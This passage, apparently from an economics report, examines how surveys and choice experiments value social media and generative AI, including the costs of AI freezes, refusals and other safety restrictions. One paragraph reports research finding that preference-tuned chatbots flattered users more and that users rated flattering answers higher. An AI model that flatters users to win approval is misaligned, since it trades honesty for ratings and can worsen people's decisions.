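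Free digital services are easier to study than oil spills because respondents know the product and researchers can carry out some of the choices. Researchers can therefore directly test each of Hausman's complaints.

**Hypothetical bias.** Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked another 2,878 people the Facebook question without telling them that anyone's choice would count. The median WTA was $13.80 in 2016 and $9.18 in 2017. The real-money medians were 3.5 and 4.1 times as high. The two groups answered almost identically at an offer of $1, but their answers diverged as the offers increased.

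Hausman complained that surveys overstate values, but this survey understated them. Both errors may occur because people exaggerate what they are ready to give up. They overstate how much money they would pay, and they seem to overstate how readily they would leave Facebook when asked what payment they would accept. But many people like to think they could do without Facebook, and fewer would say this of a search engine, so multiplying the survey values for search or AI by 3.5 would be a guess.

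**Sensitivity to the length of the loss.** In another experiment with real consequences, 1,499 people considered giving up Facebook for one week, two weeks or a month. The median valuations were $3.92, $10.53 and $17.61, lower than the earlier figures because the sample included people who did not use Facebook. Respondents were clearly more sensitive to the size of the loss than those in the bird survey, but their valuations did not rise in proportion to time. The median for two weeks was 2.7 times that for one week, while the median for a month was only 1.7 times that for two weeks.

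Monthly values may not scale directly to a year-long withdrawal. The GDP-B study multiplies the monthly figure by twelve but mentions hypothetical experiments in which a year was worth closer to ten times a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey of AI users that multiplying by twelve could instead understate the annual value. During a long absence, people have time to find substitutes, which lowers the monthly loss, but they cannot put tasks off until the service returns, which raises it.

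**The gap between WTA and WTP.** In *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?*, Sunstein (2018) asked some users the most they would pay for a month of Facebook (WTP) and others the least they would accept to stop using it for a month (WTA). The median WTP was $1 and the median WTA was $59. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), WTA is only about twice WTP in many experiments. The report attributes this usual gap to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they have it. Tight budgets cannot explain a gap as large as Sunstein's, since most Facebook users could afford more than a dollar.

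Sunstein (2019), in *Valuing Facebook*, found a similarly large disparity in a national survey that also covered Twitter, YouTube and Instagram, and offered two explanations. People may give protest answers because they resent being charged for something that has always been free. The $1 would then be meaningless and the $59 the better guide. Or social media platforms may be "wasting time goods", on which people spend hours but which they do not, on reflection, think are worth much money. In that case, the $1 may be closer to the truth. Protest answers should matter less for a product many people already pay for, such as a chatbot subscription.

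The 2018 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues contains a comparable gap. They showed 503 Americans sets of three losses, such as a year without search engines or a year of earning $1,000 less, and asked which was best and which was worst. Because the money was presented as lost income, the results are closer to WTP. The researchers took the close correlation (0.91) between these values and those from Google Surveys as support for both methods, but values can correlate closely and still differ greatly in size. The implied value of a year of search engines was below $650, compared with a WTA of $17,530. The low values are also hard to believe, since the implied loss from a year without meeting friends in person was only $866.

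The choice between WTP and WTA can easily change a safety decision. If Sunstein's medians are typical of 202 million American users, a year of Facebook is worth $2.4 billion by WTP and $143 billion by WTA. A withdrawal that prevented $50 billion of harm would pass under WTP but fail under WTA. WTA is the right measure for a withdrawal, but neither measure clearly fits a freeze on AI, and there the choice between them could matter more than any improvement in the survey.

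### Four weeks without Facebook

So far the argument has assumed that people know what a service does for them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by paying people to leave Facebook. They asked 2,743 American users for the least each would accept to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm elections. The median was $100 and the average was $180. They then randomly assigned the 61 percent who wanted less than $102 either to receive $102 to deactivate or to carry on as usual.

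Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online, including on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized. They also reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. Deactivation had also reduced the payment they wanted for another four weeks off Facebook by up to 14 percent.

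If the lower valuation is the better-informed one, a survey of current users overstates consumer surplus by around a seventh, which is a small error next to the others in this section. In an earlier abstract, Allcott, Braghieri and their coauthors called any such bias likely minor relative to Facebook's surplus. In the published abstract, they warned more cautiously that traditional metrics may overstate that surplus. The higher valuation may also have been accurate when users gave it, because a month away weakens a habit, and someone who has lost the habit loses less by staying away.

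The rise in well-being is harder to reconcile with the valuations. People demanded about $100 to give up Facebook for a month and then felt slightly better without it. If well-being is the right measure of welfare, the foregone benefit for these users was negative, and no percentage reduction in their WTA would make it negative. But people also care about things other than how they feel, such as following the news, and those who had just spent a month away still wanted a substantial sum to do it again, when they must have known what it was like. They may have wanted compensation partly for missing out while their friends stayed on the site, and that loss would change if everyone lost access together.

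The well-being comparison also excluded the 39 percent of users who wanted $102 or more, so it provides no evidence about their well-being. They may include the people for whom Facebook is most useful, and they account for most of its measured value.

People could also undervalue a service. Sunstein (2025) points out in *Willingness To Pay* that WTP and WTA are especially imperfect guides to welfare when people have no experience of a good. A user who has never tried next year's AI model could easily underestimate its value, so Facebook's 14 percent is no basis for adjusting the estimated cost of a freeze.

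### Asking the same question every year

Brynjolfsson and colleagues intended their method mainly for tracking changes in value, and several of its errors are smaller when it is used that way. If survey answers were always a quarter of the true values, the percentage change from year to year would still be correct. This held only roughly for Facebook, whose median value fell between 2016 and 2017 by 22 percent when choices had consequences and by 33 percent when they did not. A steady gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay would cancel in the same way, as would a constant tendency to overvalue a product.

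Sampling error does not cancel when one year's median is subtracted from another's, and the difference is more uncertain than either median. Estimating even one year's Facebook median to within $10 would take about 6,000 respondents. Repeating the survey also doesn't help when the bias changes. If users gradually discover that a product wastes their time, or grow used to paying for it, the measured change in value will partly reflect a change in how they answer. This is a particular risk for AI, which many people are still learning to use. Repeated surveys still leave out effects on non-users, and they provide no way to convert a monthly loss into a yearly one.

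Even a stable bias distorts the dollar amounts that a cost-benefit analysis compares. Suppose people say a chatbot is worth $10 a month this year and $12 next year, and the true values are four times as high. The survey's growth rate of 20 percent is correct, but an official who used the survey to estimate the cost of a one-year freeze would enter $2 a month instead of $8.

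## Choice experiments on generative AI

In their 2026 study of chatbots, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used much the same method as they had for Facebook, but they did not carry out any participant's choice, so the answers are hypothetical. For Facebook, the median valuation was about four times as high with real money as with hypothetical choices. Nobody has run the same comparison for AI.

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept only those who had used generative AI. They had 1,491 usable answers in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up access to AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a single sum of money. The sum was $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500, chosen at random, so about 270 people saw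 each offer in 2026.

The researchers then fitted the same kind of curve as they had for Facebook, known as a logit model:

ln(share who accept ÷ share who refuse) = α + β × ln(offer in dollars)

Here β is the slope, which measures how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. Three results follow from the fitted curve:

median WTA = e^(−α/β)

mean WTA = area under the share who refuse, from an offer of $0 to an offer of $500

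annual surplus = mean WTA × number of users × 12

The area gives the mean because each person adds one dollar to it for every dollar they would turn down. Someone who wants $80 refuses every offer below $80, and so adds $80. Someone who would refuse $500 adds $500, no matter how much more they would want.

| | 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA for a month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA for a month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
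| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus for a year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The paper's results table gives a 2025 median of $3.39, but the text also uses $2.27. The lower figure makes the increase to 2026 look fivefold, while the table implies a little over threefold. With either figure, the typical user's valuation started very low. In a smaller survey of 502 people in late 2024, the median was $0.52.

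Half of users in 2026 would have given up AI for a month for about $11, so the mean of $124.50 is pulled up by a minority who value it far more. How often people used AI was the best predictor of their valuation. The median valuation was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for otherwise similar infrequent users, and using AI at work added $9.10. A paid subscription added only $2.90, perhaps because willingness to accept is already net of the fee.

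Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed another 2,000 people in July 2026 and raised their estimate of the total annual value to $183 billion. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came entirely from new users. At $124.50 or less per user per month, that total implies at least 122 million users.

### How the $500 cap sets the total

In March 2026, 12 percent of respondents refused $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the mean, or almost half. The researchers acknowledge that counting them this way may make the total too low, since some would presumably refuse much larger offers.

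The published median and mean are enough to work out how much difference a higher cap would make. The fitted curve has only two unknowns, α and the slope β. The median of $11.48 gives α = −β × ln(11.48), and β must then produce the published mean of $124.50 when the curve stops at $500. A slope of 0.41 does this, while 0.50 gives a mean of $105 and 0.33 gives $144.

A separate result in the paper supports this reconstruction. In a regression that also controls for demographics, a one-unit increase in the log of the offer raises the chance of acceptance by 8.7 percentage points on average. A slope of 0.41 implies an increase of 8.5 points.

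Only the $500 row below comes from the paper. The others are calculations from the reconstructed curve, using the same 115.3 million users.

| Highest WTA counted | Mean WTA for a month | Consumer surplus for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $90 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $278 billion |
| $10,000 | about $920 | about $1.3 trillion |
| No cap | Infinite | Infinite |

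The mean in the last row is infinite because the slope is below one. On this curve, doubling a large offer reduces the share of people who refuse it by only about a quarter. Raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 adds about $77 to the mean, and each further doubling adds roughly one and a half times as much as the one before. These additions would shrink towards zero only if the slope were above one.

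Nobody's WTA is infinite, so the reconstructed curve must be wrong somewhere, and it appears to be wrong at $500. It predicts that 17.5 percent of people would refuse that offer, but only 12 percent did. With about 270 people per offer, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 12 percent refuse $500, raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 can add at most 12 percent of the extra $500, or $60. The $201 in the table is therefore probably too high, and about $185 is a better upper limit.

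The answers don't show how many people would also refuse $2,000 or $10,000, and a decision about withdrawal can depend on that. If removing AI from the United States for a year would prevent $500 billion of expected harm, withdrawal passes a cost-benefit test when valuations are capped at $1,000 but fails when they are capped at $10,000. Researchers would have to make larger offers and, ideally, honor a few of them, because surveying more people with the same seven offers would not settle the question.

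### Did the average user's valuation rise by 27 percent?

A survey repeated with the same cap could still show whether AI is becoming more valuable to its users. The 2025 and 2026 figures may not share a cap, however. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of lecture slides, presents the answers behind a mean of $98. The offers there were different from those in the paper:

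| Offer | Share who would give up AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 44.1% |
| $3 | 49.4% |
| $7 | 53.5% |
| $20 | 57.9% |
| $55 | 71.6% |
| $150 | 72.5% |
| $400 | 87.8% |

If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve for the share who refuse is about $98 for offers up to $400. With offers on a logarithmic scale, acceptance reaches half at about $3.40. Both numbers match the paper's results for 2025, so the $98 figure probably covers offers up to $400, and the $124.50 figure offers up to $500.

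Cutting off the reconstructed 2026 curve at $400 lowers its mean to about $106. On that basis, the average user's valuation rose by around 8 percent rather than 27 percent, and the national total rose from $116 billion to $147 billion. This comparison is rough because one mean comes from straight lines and the other from a fitted curve.

The date of the first survey is also unclear. Collis describes a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024 and multiplies the $98 by 82.3 million users to get $97 billion for that year. The paper multiplies the same $98 by 98.8 million users to get $116 billion for 2025. If both totals come from the same survey, the difference is due only to the number of users.

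### One person, one month, every chatbot

Respondents considered losing every chatbot at once, which is close to what a withdrawal would do. Losing a single product would cost most of them much less, because they could switch to another. (The questionnaire in the paper's appendix has "any AI tool" where the main text has "all AI tools", so a few people may have imagined losing only one.)

The offer also applied to the respondent alone. A freelance translator who gives up AI while competitors keep it could lose clients to them, and would want compensation for that. If everyone lost AI, those competitors would slow down too. But someone who gives up AI for a month can still ask a colleague to run a question through it, which they couldn't do if everyone lost access.

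Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several other things that their total leaves out:

- AI companies' profits
- costs and benefits to other people, and longer-term effects such as digital addiction, the loss or gain of expertise and changes in the rate of scientific discovery
- AI built into other services, such as search results and customer-service chatbots, which respondents may not have had in mind
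- any extra loss from going without AI for longer than a month

The total also covers only users aged 18 to 64, although the survey itself had older respondents.

People who sign up for online studies may be keener on AI than other users, which would push the estimate up. The researchers are less concerned about this because they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from a separate national study. That corrects only the number of users, so the estimate of how much each one values AI could still be too high.

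Payment data suggest the problem could be serious. About a quarter of the respondents in March 2026 had a paid subscription, including those whose employer paid. If they are typical of the 56 percent of adults who use AI, about 14 percent of all adults have one. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in the credit and debit card records of 174 million American consumers that only 2.9 percent were paying one of the four main AI providers in April 2026.

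Card records leave out plans that employers pay for and may miss subscriptions bought through an app store. Employer-paid plans can't explain most of the gap, though, because in another Prolific survey in June 2026, 79 percent of users with a paid ChatGPT plan paid for it themselves. If Prolific users are several times as likely as other AI users to subscribe, they probably also use AI more intensively, and intensity of use was the strongest predictor of WTA.

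The card data are compatible with the survey valuations. Nearly all the subscribers whom Egan and colleagues observed paid $30 a month or less, whereas the 2026 survey curve implies that about 44 percent of AI users would want more than $20 to go without AI for a month. Someone who declines a $20 subscription still has the free version. Subscriptions therefore show how much more the paid version is worth than the free one, while WTA for all AI tools measures the value of having AI at all.

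Egan and colleagues also found that consumers differ much more in how much they like AI in general than in which providers they prefer, and that they increasingly treat the services as close substitutes. This limits how much most consumers would lose if a government blocked one company's chatbot, because they value its rivals almost as much.

### Putting a price on one feature

A safety restriction leaves people with a chatbot that does less. To value the features they lose, researchers can describe two versions of a chatbot, vary their features and prices at random, and ask people which they would choose. If people often pick a more expensive version to get a certain feature, that feature must be worth a lot to them.

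The usual analysis gives every plan a score, which adds up a coefficient for each of its features and a coefficient for each dollar of its price. The higher a plan's score relative to its rival's, the more likely people are to choose it. The value of a feature is then the price increase that would exactly cancel its effect on the score:

value of a feature = −(coefficient on the feature ÷ coefficient on price)

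The minus sign is needed because the price coefficient is negative. Suppose each extra dollar a month lowers a plan's score by 0.05, and refusing detailed chemistry questions lowers it by 0.10. The value of the refusals is −(−0.10 ÷ −0.05) = −2, a loss of $2 a month.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) applied this method to 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each person made six choices between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

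| Feature | Value a month | Effect on the chance of choosing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | +11.6 percentage points |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points |

The middle column follows from the right-hand one, since each extra dollar a month lowered the chance of choosing a plan by about one percentage point. People valued the absence of human review more when they had sensitive tasks in mind, at $15.24 a month for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive.

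Zou studied human review as a privacy issue, but it can also be part of a safety measure. If a government required AI companies to have staff read conversations to catch people planning attacks, the loss of privacy would cost about $15 billion a year, at $11.20 a month for each of 115 million users. That is around a tenth of the survey estimate for losing AI altogether. It is probably too high, because reviewers would read only a small share of conversations and some companies already review some of them.

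When the government is considering a restriction on an AI feature, this design has two advantages over offering people money to give up AI. People choose between a chatbot with the feature and one without it, which is the comparison the government needs to make. The estimate also comes from choices at ordinary subscription prices, so it does not depend on how large a payment a few people would refuse.

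The design also has weaknesses. Zou left out the "neither" answers when estimating the values, so the results cannot show how many people would stop using AI if companies imposed an unwelcome feature. The values also come from hypothetical choices. Finally, they measure willingness to pay for an improvement, whereas a restriction takes away something people already have. Sunstein's Facebook surveys showed that people can demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

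Some users may also place a positive value on restrictions. A parent, for example, might pay extra for an assistant that refuses to discuss certain subjects with a child. A choice experiment can detect this preference, unlike an experiment that only offers people money to give up a feature.

### Blind comparisons between models

People can value a model more reliably after trying it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people in 52 countries talk to four unnamed models side by side. One was a standard Llama model. The researchers had trained two others further on people's ratings of earlier answers, one on everyone's pooled ratings and the other with adjustments for each person. The fourth had a description of the user in its instructions.

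After each set of conversations, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, from $0 to $10. A random draw then set the price, as in the smartphone-camera experiment. This procedure, known as Becker–DeGroot–Marschak, rewards honest bids when the purchases are real, but in this study they were hypothetical, so participants lost no money by bidding carelessly.

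Participants bid $0.43 a week more for the individually adjusted model than for the standard one, or about $1.86 a month. Compared with the standard model, they bid $0.33 a week more for the model trained on everyone's ratings and $0.22 a week less for the one with a description of the user. These sums are small, but so were the differences between the models. Three of the four always used the same underlying 8-billion-parameter model, which was far smaller than the leading commercial models of the time. The premiums are therefore weak evidence of the value of a new generation of AI.

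Kirk and colleagues also studied why people preferred the models with extra training. Those models wrote longer answers, flattered users more and behaved more like a friend. Even among answers of the same length, people rated the more flattering ones higher. This is a problem for using such bids in safety decisions. If a regulator made companies reduce flattery, users' bids would probably fall, and the analysis would record a loss even if people made better decisions as a result. The Facebook deactivation experiment raised the same doubt about whether people's valuations match what is good for them.

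*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) came closer to valuing a new generation of models. It used data from LMArena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Caoui estimated from the votes how much people liked each model for different kinds of request, then compared the models available in July 2024 with those available in July 2025.

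Consumer surplus per user was 38 percent higher with the 2025 models if people picked the best model for every request, and 54 percent higher if they stuck to one company. The votes don't include prices, so Caoui applied these percentages to the survey estimate of $98 a month, which gave a gain of $37.40 to $52.90 a month for each user.

By this estimate, a freeze on new models in July 2024 would have been costing 98.8 million users a total of $44 billion to $63 billion a year by July 2025. The loss over the first twelve months would have been smaller, because the better models arrived gradually.

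Developers could also have recovered part of this loss during a freeze. Caoui attributes 61 percent of the average user's gain to better model intelligence and the rest to features such as tone, readability and formatting, which developers can improve by training an existing model further. If they had made all of those improvements during the freeze, the loss by July 2025 would have been $27 billion to $38 billion a year. The loss would have varied by use, since intelligence accounted for 71 percent of the gain in coding but little more than half in practical guidance. Demirer and colleagues also found that demand for intelligence varies widely across applications.

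The dollar amounts are much less certain than the range suggests. Caoui treats $98 as the value of AI in July 2024, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues use it for July 2025. If the later date is right, the same percentages imply a gain of only $27 to $34 a month. The percentage increase also depends both on how much better one model is than another and on how much either is worth compared with having no AI, and votes between two models are weaker evidence of the second. Visitors to a model-comparison site may also care more about quality than most users do.

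The repeated surveys provide a partial check. If each year's models were worth 38 to 54 percent more to every user, the average WTA should have risen quickly. It rose by between 8 and 27 percent up to March 2026, then slipped by July. This does not refute Caoui, because new users may value AI less than earlier adopters, lowering the average even if existing users gained. Researchers could separate the two effects by surveying the same people every year.

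### Refusals, slower access and older models

Caoui's estimate is the closest to a valuation of older models, but it relies on a dollar figure from a different study. Researchers do not appear to have asked users, in any published experiment, how much they would pay to keep next year's model rather than go back to this year's.

There is some evidence on how people respond to slower access, but no estimate of its effect in monetary terms. Caoui found that people liked reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, less than other models with the same benchmark scores, and attributed this to the wait. *Choosing the Future of Learning*, a choice experiment on educational chatbots with 1,705 respondents, included speed and availability among nine features. The most influential features were the accuracy of answers and the "subjective norm" (whether people who matter to the user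 approve of the tool).

Researchers may soon be able to estimate how much students would pay to avoid limits on chatbot use. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, registered an experiment with 2,310 people aged 18 to 25 in six European countries, but have not posted results. Participants make eight choices between chatbot subscriptions that differ in price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits, image generation and the tasks they cover. A restriction could change several of these features.

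Benedetti and Blasco also planned to tell a random half of the participants that basic AI skills make a job interview about 20 percent more likely. If that one sentence changes what students would pay for a chatbot, their valuations are not yet settled, and an estimate of the welfare lost to a restriction could soon be out of date.

Refusals are the most direct effect of many safety restrictions, and nobody seems to have published a value for them. The method Zou used for privacy would work, with participants choosing between plans that refuse different kinds of request. Letting participants use the restricted versions for a few weeks before they choose would be better still, since few people know in advance how often a chatbot would refuse their requests.

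The experiment would also need many participants, because a narrow restriction may affect very few users. Suppose one user in a hundred needs the blocked chemistry answers and would pay $200 a month to keep them, while the other ninety-nine do not care. The average loss is $2 a month, or about $2.8 billion a year across 115 million users. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about twenty of the people who bear that loss, so researchers would need to recruit chemists separately and weight their answers by their share of all users.

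## Experiments that count effects on other people

The chatbot surveys offered each person money to give up AI while everyone else kept it, whereas a general ban would take AI away from everyone. The loss from a ban can therefore be much smaller or larger than those surveys imply, and a ban can even leave people better off.

Suppose Dana and Eli are competing for a $1,000 scholarship for the better essay. A free chatbot improves their essays, but a student who uses it learns less, a loss each of them values at $60. If both use the chatbot, or neither does, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one uses it, that student's chance is 80 percent. The table shows what Dana can expect on average, and Eli's results are the same with the roles reversed.

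| | Eli uses AI | Eli does not |
|---|---|---|
| Dana uses AI | $440 | $740 |
| Dana does not | $200 | $500 |

Dana and Eli are each $240 better off using AI, whatever the other does, so both use it. A researcher who offered each student money to stop would record a willingness to accept (WTA) of $240 each, or $480 in total. But if the college removed AI for both, each would go from $440 to $500, a combined gain of $120. The survey answers would imply that the same ban causes a loss of $480.

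Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separate the two quantities. Let u(1, X) be the welfare of someone who uses a product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the welfare of someone who does not. With a price of p:

individual consumer surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

product market surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, 0)

Individual consumer surplus compares using the product with being the only one to give it up. Product market surplus compares using it with a world where nobody has it. The gap between them is u(0, 0) − u(0, X), the harm that other people's use does to a non-user. For Dana, individual consumer surplus is $240 and product market surplus is −$60, so the gap is $300, which equals $500 − $200.

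Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for cases where a person's individual surplus is positive but their product market surplus is negative. When a product is withdrawn, the benefit consumers forgo is the product market surplus, summed over users and non-users. Most earlier studies assume that other people's use has no effect on non-users, which makes individual surplus and product market surplus equal.

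### TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn and colleagues measured both quantities in the summer of 2023, in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. Students who used TikTok or Instagram answered three questions about going without it for four weeks:

1. What payment would you need to deactivate your account while other students keep theirs?
2. What payment would you need if we had also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate for money?
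3. What would you pay, or what payment would you need, for all participating students to deactivate, including you?

The researchers narrowed down each answer with a series of offers. To give students a reason to answer truthfully, they said they might carry out the choices of one randomly selected student at each university. In the third question, the other students would receive the payments they had asked for in the second, so nobody had to worry about leaving classmates worse off.

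The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) restates the published results. The figures below are for users of each platform.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
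| Share who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |
| Share who say they would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the platform while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Adding the two amounts gives $79, an estimate of the harm to a user who is left out. Students who did not use TikTok provide a check on this estimate because they were already left out. They would have paid an average of $65 for others to deactivate their accounts, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. For Instagram, the corresponding estimates are $53 from users and $39 from non-users, though only 25 non-users took part.

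Students might have given negative answers to the third question for any product, perhaps because some resent technology companies. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students still put a positive value on these apps when everyone would lose them, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them. But the collective value was lower than the individual value even for maps, so part of the gap for TikTok may have causes other than being left out.

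The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median Instagram user would have had to be paid about $10 to agree to a campus-wide deactivation, and a minority with strong objections to the platform made the average negative. The last two rows of the table also differ on which platform has more trapped users. The last row comes from a hypothetical question about the whole world, and the row above it from choices about one campus for four weeks.

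Bursztyn and colleagues also found that only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users they approached were willing to join the deactivation study. Some who declined said they feared missing out. If those who declined would have needed an average payment of more than about $32 to accept everyone leaving TikTok, the average payment needed across all users would be positive. For Instagram, the threshold is about $5, and neither amount is implausible.

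The researchers had said they would arrange a campus-wide deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. They never did, so no such deactivation took place. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of reaching that threshold at 45 percent on average, which gave them some incentive to take the question seriously, but a weak one.

Answers to the second question suggest that a pause that relies on voluntary agreement may not hold. The average TikTok user still wanted $39 to quit even if others had been asked to quit too. A student who would vote for everyone to leave may therefore stay on after the others have gone, just as Dana would gain by using AI after Eli had stopped.

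### Parents and AI subscriptions

Researchers do not appear to have asked these three questions about a chatbot in any published experiment. The closest evidence is from parents deciding whether to buy AI for their teenagers. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments, beginning in spring 2025, with more than 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

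In the main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. They gave one answer for each of four scenarios, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI. For one parent in every hundred, Bursztyn and colleagues drew a price at random and carried out that parent's choice, using the scenario closest to actual use. This gave parents a reason to answer truthfully, but the procedure was hard to follow. Only 49.9 percent of parents passed the comprehension check, and the researchers excluded the rest.

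Average willingness to pay (WTP) rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. As use rose from 20 to 80 percent, WTP rose by about $11, or more than 60 percent. Parents who see all four scenarios side by side may feel they ought to give different answers, so the researchers also ran a version in which each of 186 parents saw only one. In that version, the rise was smaller but still substantial, from $17.98 at 20 percent use to $26.02 at 80 percent.

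This increase does not establish that AI is a trap. A product can be a trap even if WTP does not rise with other people's use. In the scholarship example, Dana would pay $240 whether or not Eli uses AI, yet removing it helps them both. WTP can also rise for a product that people would miss if everyone lost it. A straight line through the parents' answers implies a WTP of about $14 if no other teenager used AI, and about $29 if 80 percent did. If other teenagers' use harmed only the children without AI, a subscription at 80 percent use would still leave the average family about $14 better off than in a world without AI. Removing AI from everyone would help these families only if other teenagers' use also harmed children who had it, for instance by raising the standard for a good grade.

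Finding out whether parents might prefer a collective limit therefore requires asking them about one. The researchers asked whether parents would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools and that students learn as they had before. Among parents who had read only that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks, 44 percent said yes. The other parents also read about a field experiment in which high-school students with access to GPT later scored nearly 20 percent lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. Of these parents, 57 percent said yes.

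The warning also changed parents' beliefs. On average, those who read it expected AI to harm students' skills, while the others expected it to help. But the warning had almost no effect on what parents would pay. Bursztyn and colleagues describe this as a rat race, in which parents buy AI so that their child does not fall behind, even though they would rather nobody had it. The researchers asked parents who favored a ban why they still let their own child use AI. The most common answer, given by about 20 percent, was that children without it would fall behind.

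The contrast between the two answers may also have a simpler cause. People may respond more readily to a warning when their answer is free, as when saying yes to a ban, than when it can cost them real money, as when bidding for a subscription. A stronger warning in a follow-up experiment did reduce parents' WTP, although WTP still rose with other teenagers' use.

Parents could also have taken other teenagers' use as a sign that AI is good. To test this, the researchers told some parents that 40 percent of teenagers used AI and others that 80 percent did. The higher figure did not significantly change parents' opinion of AI's quality or their support for a ban. This makes it less likely that they were judging quality by popularity. It also counts slightly against the rat-race explanation, since parents who want a ban because of competitive pressure might be expected to want it more when more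 teenagers use AI.

Support for a ban also depends on the product. In an experiment with 202 parents, 56 percent would have banned a math solver that gives answers, compared with 39 percent for a structured tutoring system. Support probably also depends on which research parents read about. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who learned a new topic with access to AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, and the gain persisted a week later. Parents who read about that trial instead might see less reason for a ban.

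The main gap for a cost-benefit analysis is that nobody asked the parents what they would pay for a collective limit. A limit that 57 percent support could still cause a large overall loss if the other 43 percent value AI highly.

### When other people's use helps

People who never use AI can also benefit when others use it. Suppose an accountant uses AI to save $250 worth of time on a client's tax return and lowers the fee by $200. The client has never used a chatbot and would accept $0 to give them up, but would lose $200 if a ban returned the fee to its old level. In the notation above, u(0, X) is greater than u(0, 0), so adding up individual valuations understates the loss from a ban.

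When AI makes services cheaper, an analyst can also easily mistake a transfer from workers to clients for a trap. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of whom used AI while expecting it to shrink their market. When workers and clients have the same tools, prices are based on the faster working time. A freelancer might reasonably wish that nobody had AI and still need a large payment to give it up alone. But clients gain what freelancers lose through lower rates. An analyst would therefore overstate the benefits of a ban by surveying only freelancers, or its costs by surveying only clients.

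Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can give consumers better products. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games with an AI coding agent, then sold these games to players alongside games that AI had designed alone. On average, players would pay $0.47 to play an AI-designed game instead of a basic version, and $0.37 to play a human-designed one. Telling players whether a human or AI had designed a game made no significant difference. Games designed by professionals in creative fields also did worse than those designed by AI.

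Players gain the extra $0.10 from somebody else's use of AI, but designers would lose work they valued. At the start of a task, designers would have paid $0.41 on average to design a game rather than skip the task and forgo the bonus. Part of that $0.41 is the bonus, which is a transfer and not a net loss to society, but 87.5 percent of designers also enjoyed the work at least moderately. The experiment cannot be used to estimate the total value of AI in game design, because the human designers also used AI.

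Whether customers benefit from an expert's use of AI can depend on the rules of the market. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied services where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs, such as car repairs. When experts could delegate to AI and had to be transparent about it, these markets did better than markets with human experts alone. When experts could conceal how they used AI, the gain disappeared. A transparency rule could therefore increase the benefits of AI to other people, which would make the rule's foregone benefit negative.

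Most of the evidence on whether AI harms shared knowledge is theoretical. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) describes a model in which AI draws people away from an online forum that becomes more useful as more people take part. In this model, people can end up worse off than if AI did not exist, even though each chose freely between AI and the forum.

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model a different problem, in which AI's output gets worse as more people use it because developers train later models on the output of earlier ones. In their model, two people make a joint product, and each can do their share themselves, leave it to AI or do nothing. In one illustrative case, doing the work yourself takes 2 units of effort, using AI takes 1.5, and a product made entirely by humans is worth 4.5 to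 each partner. Without AI, everyone works and ends up with 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

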